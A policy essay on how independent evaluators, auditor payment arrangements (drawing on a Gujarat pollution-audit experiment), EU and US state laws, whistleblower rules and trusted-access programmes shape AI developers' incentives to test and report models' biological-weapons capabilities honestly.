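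If outside researchers are protected, an attacker could claim to be one. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow established good practice, and would word the protection so that it did not excuse real harm. For biology, a sensible version might require evaluators to register with a trusted body beforehand, report weaknesses privately and destroy any dangerous answers they obtain. Registering with someone other than the developer would also let them run tests that only work if the developer isn't warned.

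Employees who talk to evaluators may need protection too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because they do not know what the employees shared. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator might learn little from them even with a contractual right to interview them.

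### When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

Outside evaluators also have an incentive to avoid embarrassing a developer, because the developer can choose whom to let in and may not invite them back. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the company needs access to its next model. Evaluators may therefore soften a conclusion, or raise it privately and leave it out of the published version, without anyone at the company asking them to.

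Being paid by the developer makes this worse. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors' dependence on their clients contributed to "rubber stamping" in finance before the 2008 crisis. An existing standard for AI evaluators, AEF-1, already forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. But an auditor on a fixed fee may still want to please the client to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry might pay instead, but do not yet recommend one model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, although most of the damage from a pandemic would probably exceed any policy's limit.

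The best evidence comes from an unlikely place, the textile and chemical factories of western India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards were respectable on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification.

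Nobody trusted the audit results. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 or $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they changed the system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories, and they randomly chose about half of them for a reform with four parts:

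- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit. Factories in the unreformed group reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
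- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even if each reading has only a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them rechecked, assuming the checks are independent.

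To measure how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the unreformed factories without warning the auditors. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true value was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, Duflo and colleagues write in a summary of the research that auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when the real figure was 59%.

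The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' average readings also rose, closing 50% to 70% of their gap with the repeat checks. The reform also reduced pollution. Around six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, a modest average improvement, and the dirtiest factories had improved the most. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these factories risked the most from an accurate report.

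Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more honestly where the reform applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the reform together, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They did find non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. They also argue that the parts depended on one another. For example, higher pay without checks would only have made inventing readings more profitable.

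### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had certification, rotation and threats of disqualification, and the findings suggest that these safeguards are not enough while the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. AI evaluators have a professional standard and reputations to protect, and nobody has shown that they invent results. But the experiment weakens the argument that professional pride will keep auditors honest once many firms are competing for developers' business.

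Central payment would be easy to copy. Leading developers could contribute to a fund according to their revenue, and an independent body could use it to hire evaluators at a rate that covered proper biology testing. Random assignment would be harder, because very few organisations can assess whether a model would help someone culture a virus. In the experiment's first year, by contrast, 42 audit firms were active, and any of them could measure smoke from a boiler. The independent body might have only three or four qualified teams to choose from, but picking one at random would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient.

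Repeat checks work well for some biology tests and poorly for others. A second team can rerun a question benchmark on the same saved copy of a model and expect nearly the same score. Developers also run few enough tests of this kind that a checker could repeat every one. But expert opinions can vary as widely as the chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 did. If two expert panels disagree that much, it may be impossible to tell which was wrong, and paying evaluators for agreement would tempt them to guess what the other panel would say. For uplift trials and expert red-teaming, a checker could instead confirm that the team followed its registered plan and included every participant in its report.

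Gujarat's regulator could also fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity. Factories polluted less because honest reports went to someone who could punish them. An honest audit of an AI model would create no such pressure if it went only to the developer. Cheating might also be harder to spot from AI test results alone. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just under the limit was visible because auditors had filed so many. A developer that publishes a handful of biology scores per model could nudge one below the threshold each time, and a pattern would take years to emerge.

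Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' behavior depends on who pays them and who checks their work, but it does not show how large the effect would be for AI.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. If the companies do what they promised, embedded evaluators could do much of an auditor's work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model develop in training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. They could notice that a planned biology study had been dropped, which no outsider testing the finished model could do.

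Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The funding is generous, but it should not come from the developer being evaluated. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks pooled or government funds should pay in the long run, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that, at a minimum, an independent evaluator should not belong to an AI developer, have other significant business with one,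 or accept payment that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It earns money by helping clients use Claude, so it has a reason to avoid findings that would restrict Claude. Because Accenture is large, it could survive losing Anthropic as a client more easily than a small non-profit could. But the arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one, because the audited company chose the auditor and pays it.

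Anthropic's agreement is not exclusive, and METR has since joined. AFP reported that METR was discussing a role it would fund itself, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. By mid-October, six METR researchers had employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a director at a security company, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and said that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

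He has a point about volume. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. But six researchers could properly examine one narrow subject, such as every biology test behind a single release.

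ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. Using several evaluators could provide something like the repeat checks in Gujarat if METR re-examined a random sample of Accenture's work and published any disagreements. If each evaluator covers a different subject, nobody will check any evaluator's work.

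OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four study AI behaviour, and the first assessments concern safeguards during training and internal use, and alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend. A biology capability test could therefore remain as weak as before, and none of the four would have a reason to examine it. OpenAI will share saved copies of models, source code and evaluation data as each assessment requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mother Jones makes the same criticism and adds that Transluce may see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

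Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as thezvi quotes them, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

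If a biologist told an evaluator bound by such terms that managers had cancelled a worrying study, the evaluator could report it only with a supporting document or OpenAI's confirmation. Apollo has at least kept the right to say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

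## What laws and government agreements require

OpenAI and Anthropic invited the evaluators who work inside them and could let those invitations lapse, but a law can remove that choice. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models that cover biological weapons, while the US federal government has so far relied on requests and voluntary promises. The EU's rules are the most specific about how to test. The American state laws mainly require a developer to write, publish and follow a safety policy, usually called a framework.

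| Instrument | Must the developer test for biological capability? | Who checks? | What must it disclose, and to whom? | Maximum penalty | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Yes, if it follows the code | The EU's AI Office and, with exemptions, independent evaluators | A full report to the AI Office before release; sometimes a summary to the public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
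| California SB 53 | Only as its own framework provides | The state attorney general; no audit | Its framework, and a summary of its risk assessments at each release, to the public | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Only as its own framework provides | The state attorney general; no audit | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
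| Illinois SB 315 | Only as its own framework provides | An independent auditor every year; the state attorney general | Much the same as in California, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration from 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | State-approved verifiers, if the developer hires one | Nothing | None for developers | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
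| California AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors | Nothing; auditors give information to the state | For auditors, removal from the register and referral for enforcement | From 1 January 2029 |
| 2026 executive order | No; it invites companies to submit models | The federal government | Nothing compulsory | None | Since 2026 |
| White House accord | No legal duty | An outside auditor | Nothing compulsory | None | Since 29 September 2026 |

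### The EU's standard for testing

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models pose. In July 2025 the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these developers, released a code of practice to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but a developer that does not adopt it must show in another way that it complies, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Ignoring the code therefore creates extra work and legal uncertainty.

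The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) lists four risks that every signatory must assess, and one of them covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A signatory therefore can't decide that biology is irrelevant to its product. The chapter is also fairly specific about the quality of the tests:

- Testers must match the elicitation that a relevant attacker could manage, for example by adding tools, improving prompts and training the model further.
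- They need suitable access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- They need enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.
- The results must be scientifically sound. A developer can support this by showing that its samples were large enough and by reporting statistical power, the chance that a study would detect a real effect.

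These rules address several weaknesses in earlier biology tests. OpenAI's testers reportedly had less than a week with o3 in 2025, far short of 20 business days. The laboratory trial with 153 novices would probably not have detected a doubling of the odds of success, so a developer would struggle to present a similar trial as proof of safety. But the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum, and words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave room for argument.

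The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to send the AI Office a report before release. In it, the developer must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, explain how it decided to proceed, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is close to specifying what evidence would have changed the verdict, which none of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues scored in 2025 did.

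The public may see much less than the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish high-level summaries of their reports when this would help reduce risks, and they must keep detailed records for at least ten years. The AI Office could therefore catch a developer whose public account is more reassuring than its private one, if someone there compares the two.

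### How a developer may skip outside evaluation

The code also requires tests by outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer for money, operations or management. It allows two exemptions.

A developer may skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that either was on the market before the code came out or has passed the full risk assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

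This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, because evaluators are scarce. But it relies on benchmarks, many of which no longer distinguish well between the best models.

Small increases in capability could also add up. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the code appears to let an exempt model become the reference for the next one if it has otherwise completed the assessment. If each of five successive models scored two points higher than the one before, and the developer dismissed every rise as minor, the fifth would score ten points above the original reference without any of the five having required outside testing. The code does call for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors, and the AI Office can question a comparison it finds unconvincing.

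The other exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must search early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. There are so few evaluators that a developer could search in good faith and find none. But the developer also negotiates the pay and confidentiality terms, so it could end up qualifying for the exemption partly because it offered terms that evaluators wouldn't accept.

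Once a model is on sale, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to it and to a version with few safeguards, unless the similar-model exemption applies. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and they generally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour researchers requested in 2024.

### Following your own policy or meeting an outside standard

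California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are similar in design.

The Illinois law is the most detailed of the three on checking. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that one chamber passed to the other, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes its strictest duties apply. The "catastrophic risk" it addresses includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, if that help could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident.

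The definition excludes information already public in substantially similar form. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a law firm's briefing, notes that California and New York have the same exception. The Illinois text also requires the public source to be something other than a foundation model, a category that includes the models behind chatbots. A developer therefore can't use the exception just because a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. This requirement is stricter than OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards.

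The bill requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" setting thresholds, applying safeguards and using outside assessors, but it does not prescribe any biology test. The state can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework.

A legal duty to follow one's own policy is more burdensome for developers that promise more. Suppose one developer promises a laboratory trial with at least 150 novices before every major release, and another promises to "conduct such evaluations as it considers appropriate". Both release equally capable models without a trial. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the public is in the same position in both cases. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

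If the law itself required the trial, both developers would have broken it, and neither could have avoided the violation by promising less. This is the advantage of an outside standard, one the developer did not write and can't change.

A developer can also revise a policy it dislikes. Illinois would give the developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new wording and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before launching Fable 5. Under the Illinois rule, it could have published the revision after the launch.

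Legislators had good reasons to let developers write their own policies. Biology tests become outdated quickly, and a law that fixed a pass mark in 2024 might now be useless. Developers know their systems better than officials do. A compulsory test can also become the only test that anyone runs, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example of bicycle brakes. Developers also have a reason to avoid vague policies, because officials and investors may distrust a company that promises nothing definite. A framework with too little content might not legally "describe" an approach, but a court would have to decide how much is enough.

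The EU's code combines the two duties by setting an outside standard for how well a developer tests, while each developer defines the levels of risk it will accept. Those levels must be measurable, at least one must lie above what the model has reached, and the developer must allow a margin for errors such as weak elicitation. These conditions make vague promises harder to defend, although a developer could still set its levels conveniently high.

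None of these laws sets a biology test score above which a model must have particular safeguards. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, under which companies disclose information and the public makes up its own mind. This approach is weaker for biological risk because investors can protect their money by deciding not to buy, while most of the people an engineered pandemic would harm aren't buying anything from the developer.

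### What the Illinois audit adds

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Akerman writes that California and New York do not yet have a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The framework requirement also starts in 2028, according to a timeline from the technology distributor Carahsoft, but large developers must register with the state and pay a fee from January 2027.

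The engrossed bill lets auditors see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict their notes. Auditors must report any material departure from the law's requirements and assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

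An auditor with this access could find that a developer left an alarming biology result out of its published summary. The auditor could do much less about a study that the developer never promised in its framework, because the audit checks compliance. If a developer promises little and keeps its promise, the auditor can truthfully give it a clean report. The bill does not require the auditor to test the model.

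State officials may not see everything the auditor sees. The bill lets them request the audit report "with redactions", whereas the EU's AI Office receives developers' frameworks unredacted. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the bill doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic in Illinois.

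The fines are small for the largest companies. Anthropic takes in the $3 million maximum in less than half an hour. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois copied New York's limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, that only the attorney general can enforce them, and that private citizens can't sue under the law.

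If a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught skipping a study it promised, its expected fine for a first violation would be at most $500,000. The fine alone would not deter it from skipping a study that cost more than that, though bad publicity might. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, since 3% of Anthropic's revenue from the third quarter of 2026 alone would be about $500 million.

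### California's rules for people who check AI

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither obliges a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a category of approved checkers called independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for their expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the client's control. The client may pay them market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

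A developer might still want such an audit in case someone sues it over harm from its model. The law makes the existence of a proper audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in court. This may appeal most to developers that expect a good result.

From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to offer or carry out audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, and an auditor must turn down work if a business or personal connection would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement.

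The legislature weakened a rule on auditors taking jobs with the AI companies they audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join an AI company can therefore write it a favorable report and apply once the audit ends.

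If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have rules for auditors. Until then, a developer with something to hide can choose not to order an audit.

### The federal position

The US government does not require developers to submit their models for safety inspections. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed in 2026 asks companies to submit their most advanced models voluntarily, according to Semafor. A developer can refuse, or submit only the models it expects to do well. Officials could treat a refusal as a bad sign, but it would not prove that a model is dangerous.

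On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If a signatory left biology out of its auditor's task, the government would have no legal remedy.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they take part. The bill had not become law when the White House announced its accord a year later.

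Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create biological weapons, and warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions. They have a commercial reason to support common rules as well as a public-spirited one, because a developer loses fewer customers over its safeguards when its rivals have them too. But supporting such a law does not commit a company to any particular proposal for outside testing, and the law's details would determine whether it changed developers' incentive to find less risk.

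### Protection for employees who report concealed results

The Illinois bill protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

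Large developers must also let employees report anonymously through an internal channel, send the reporting employee monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those the employee has accused. California's SB 53 has similar protections, and several leading developers have their headquarters in the state.

Like other pressure from staff, these protections work better against underreporting than against under-testing. The bill prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A biologist who sees managers remove an alarming score and publish a misleading summary can therefore report a likely violation. If managers instead refuse to fund the study, her position depends on what the framework promised. If it promised that study, she can again report a violation.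 If it promised only "appropriate" evaluations, her position is weaker, because she has to show reasonable cause to believe that the model is dangerous without the study that might have shown this.

The bill's list of protected recipients leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. Two former OpenAI employees believe the company dismissed them over contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. This part of the bill would not clearly help someone dismissed for that reason, although other employment law might. The bill also does not include retaliation among the offences that carry fines of up to $3 million, so an employee would probably have to rely on laws such as the state's general Whistleblower Act.

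AB 1405 extends whistleblower protection to the staff of registered auditors by forbidding the auditors to retaliate against them. This is useful because a junior auditor may be the first to notice that a partner has softened a conclusion to keep a client.

In the EU, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that protection for AI whistleblowers had gaps. They recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for anonymous reports, and the Commission opened one that November.

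### Cost, expertise and secrecy

Critics of these laws say they cost too much for what they achieve. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate that running an auditor programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, based on an earlier version of the bill. Developers also face compliance costs, and they can reasonably complain that writing reports for several governments takes safety engineers away from improving safeguards.

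The main American duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford them. Legislators have also tried to limit duplication. SB 813 directs its agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar requirements, and Illinois would let a developer comply by following a designated federal law if that law required equivalent audits.

The EU may have a bigger problem with scope. The chapter's drafters assumed its rules would apply to 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. Many of those models would be much less capable than the leading ones, and examining them all would take staff away from the most dangerous ones. Bommasani and colleagues recommend mechanisms for updating such thresholds or replacing computing power with a better measure.

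Governments may also lack the expertise to use the reports they receive. The same drafters praised the AI Office's staff but said it had too few of them. They supported a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people, and wrote that watching the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job". In Illinois, the reports go to an emergency management agency.

Governments can gain some of the expertise they lack by hiring. The drafters pointed to the UK AI Security Institute, which recruited leading researchers through head-hunting, higher pay and faster procedures. Independent evaluators can supply knowledge of virology that officials lack, but officials still need enough expertise to recognise a weak test. Otherwise, a developer can send them a thin report, hear no objection and tell the public that the government has seen its results.

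Secrecy is harder to resolve, because developers have both good and bad reasons to withhold information. Illinois allows them to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state also exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests. These rules should reassure developers that honest answers to an auditor won't reach attackers or rivals. But the public still has to trust that the auditor challenged redactions made only to avoid embarrassment.

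### Developers abroad and open weights

These laws can apply to developers based elsewhere. The EU's duties apply when a developer places a model on the European market, and Illinois requires registration from any large developer that deploys or operates a model in the state. A foreign company that wants European or American customers therefore has a reason to comply, but one with no local offices, assets or paying customers could ignore a fine.

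Open weights make enforcement even harder. If a developer's tests were too weak and the risk turns out to be unacceptable, then under the EU's code the developer should restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. But the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is the last chance to prevent the harm. The code requires developers to assess how well their safeguards withstand attacks such as retraining the model.

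Some open-weight models will also fall outside the American laws. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not Illinois's. A developer with revenue below $500 million would be exempt from Illinois's framework and audit requirements even if its model exceeded the state's threshold. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

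Opponents of strict rules argue that such rules would burden responsible companies while attackers would switch to an unregulated model. As with OpenAI's clause about rivals, the argument holds only if the unregulated model is as useful to an attacker, which nobody can know without testing both. Governments can at least test open-weight models without the developer's permission by downloading the weights, but by then attackers can download them too.

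## Making accurate results less costly to the developer

Auditors and laws can make a worrying biology result harder to hide, but the developer is still worse off for finding it. Other remedies would reduce that disadvantage. Governments and companies can change four things that affect the developer's decision: the cost of safeguards (10 in the invented example used earlier), the cost of a test (2 in the same example), the developer's own loss if its model helps to cause a disaster, and what the rules require if it never tests.

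### Trusted access

Trusted access lowers the cost of safeguards by keeping customers who would leave under a general block. Suppose half of the safeguards' cost of 10 is business lost from professional biologists. If a programme for vetted users kept 80% of that business, safeguards would cost 6, and the developer would gain 40% less from a lax test.

Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives vetted life scientists access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser rules for biology. In September 2026, researchers could join only by invitation, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later product page, says they can apply. By default, the company keeps what Mythos users send and receive for 30 days to look for misuse.

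OpenAI runs two access schemes, one for its mainline models and one for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for the mainline models. Applicants must show who they are, that they belong to the organisation they name, and that their research fits that organisation's mission. They may then use the models only for the purposes approved in their application, such as vaccine development, genomics or supervised teaching. OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI may suspend access without a refund.

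These programmes can earn money as well as save it. When Anthropic launched a product for life scientists in October 2025, its head of biology, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said the company wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude, according to CNBC's *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced worldwide access for eligible organisations in September and published prices from 5 October. A developer that finds its model too dangerous for the public loses less revenue if it can still sell the full version to drug companies.

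Anthropic's published scores give some indication of how much its public safeguards reduce performance. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap would probably be wider on a test with only virology or drug design tasks. For protein design, Anthropic published a score for Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) but none for Fable 5.2.

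Trusted access also creates a new conflict of interest. Every approved applicant is a paying customer, so a developer that no longer gains much from a lax capability test may gain from lax vetting instead. Customers also have a reason not to look very hard for misuse. A university that discovers one of its researchers has misused the model must tell OpenAI and may lose access for everyone there.

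Vetting works best against the attacker described in the lower thresholds, a person with little training and no institution. It works less well at the higher thresholds, because Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams, some of which would pass an identity check. The five cases of possible weapons-related work that Anthropic described in September involved "working scientists", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. In 30 days of activity, the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts, but it could not tell whether the people behind them meant any harm. One request was for help with a grant application to study how changes to the chikungunya virus affect its spread and ability to evade immunity.

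Membership of a respectable organisation doesn't guarantee that a request is safe either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. A researcher can also split a dangerous project into tasks that look harmless. Thieves may also steal an approved customer's login details, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

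Developers therefore have to keep monitoring people they have already approved, which some customers dislike. Drug companies, for example, may not want an AI company to store their confidential research. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. It planned to introduce the system in stages from autumn 2026. This could make monitoring acceptable to firms that would otherwise refuse it. But if the customer organization itself were the threat, it would control the storage that held the evidence.

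Small laboratories may find the conditions for access hard to meet. GPT-Rosalind's vetted customers at launch included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Such companies already employ security staff, but a laboratory of four people can hardly appoint an insider-threat lead and divide sensitive duties among employees, two of the controls OpenAI lists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but offers access only to select institutions with service agreements.

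Money is the easier barrier to remove. OpenAI covers the cost of GPT-Rosalind for selected developers working on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Anthropic offers academic and non-profit scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project. But when it announced this, biologists and chemists could spend the credits only on its Opus models because Fable still blocked professional biology, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. A university or a public biosafety body could vet and supervise many small laboratories at once, sparing each one the paperwork. Otherwise, excluded biologists will keep complaining and switching to other models, and the developer will still lose part of what trusted access was meant to save.

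### A common standard for safeguards

Safeguards cost a developer more when its rivals have weaker ones, because blocked customers can leave. A common standard would reduce that difference. GovAI proposed the beginnings of one in 2026 in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, with seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the false-positive rate on harmless prompts.
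2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, since one model may have different protection on different platforms or for different users.
4. Specify how the required safeguards grow stronger as uplift increases within a single capability tier.
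5. Report how new findings lead to a fresh assessment of the safeguards and to changes in them.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever those researchers get looser restrictions.

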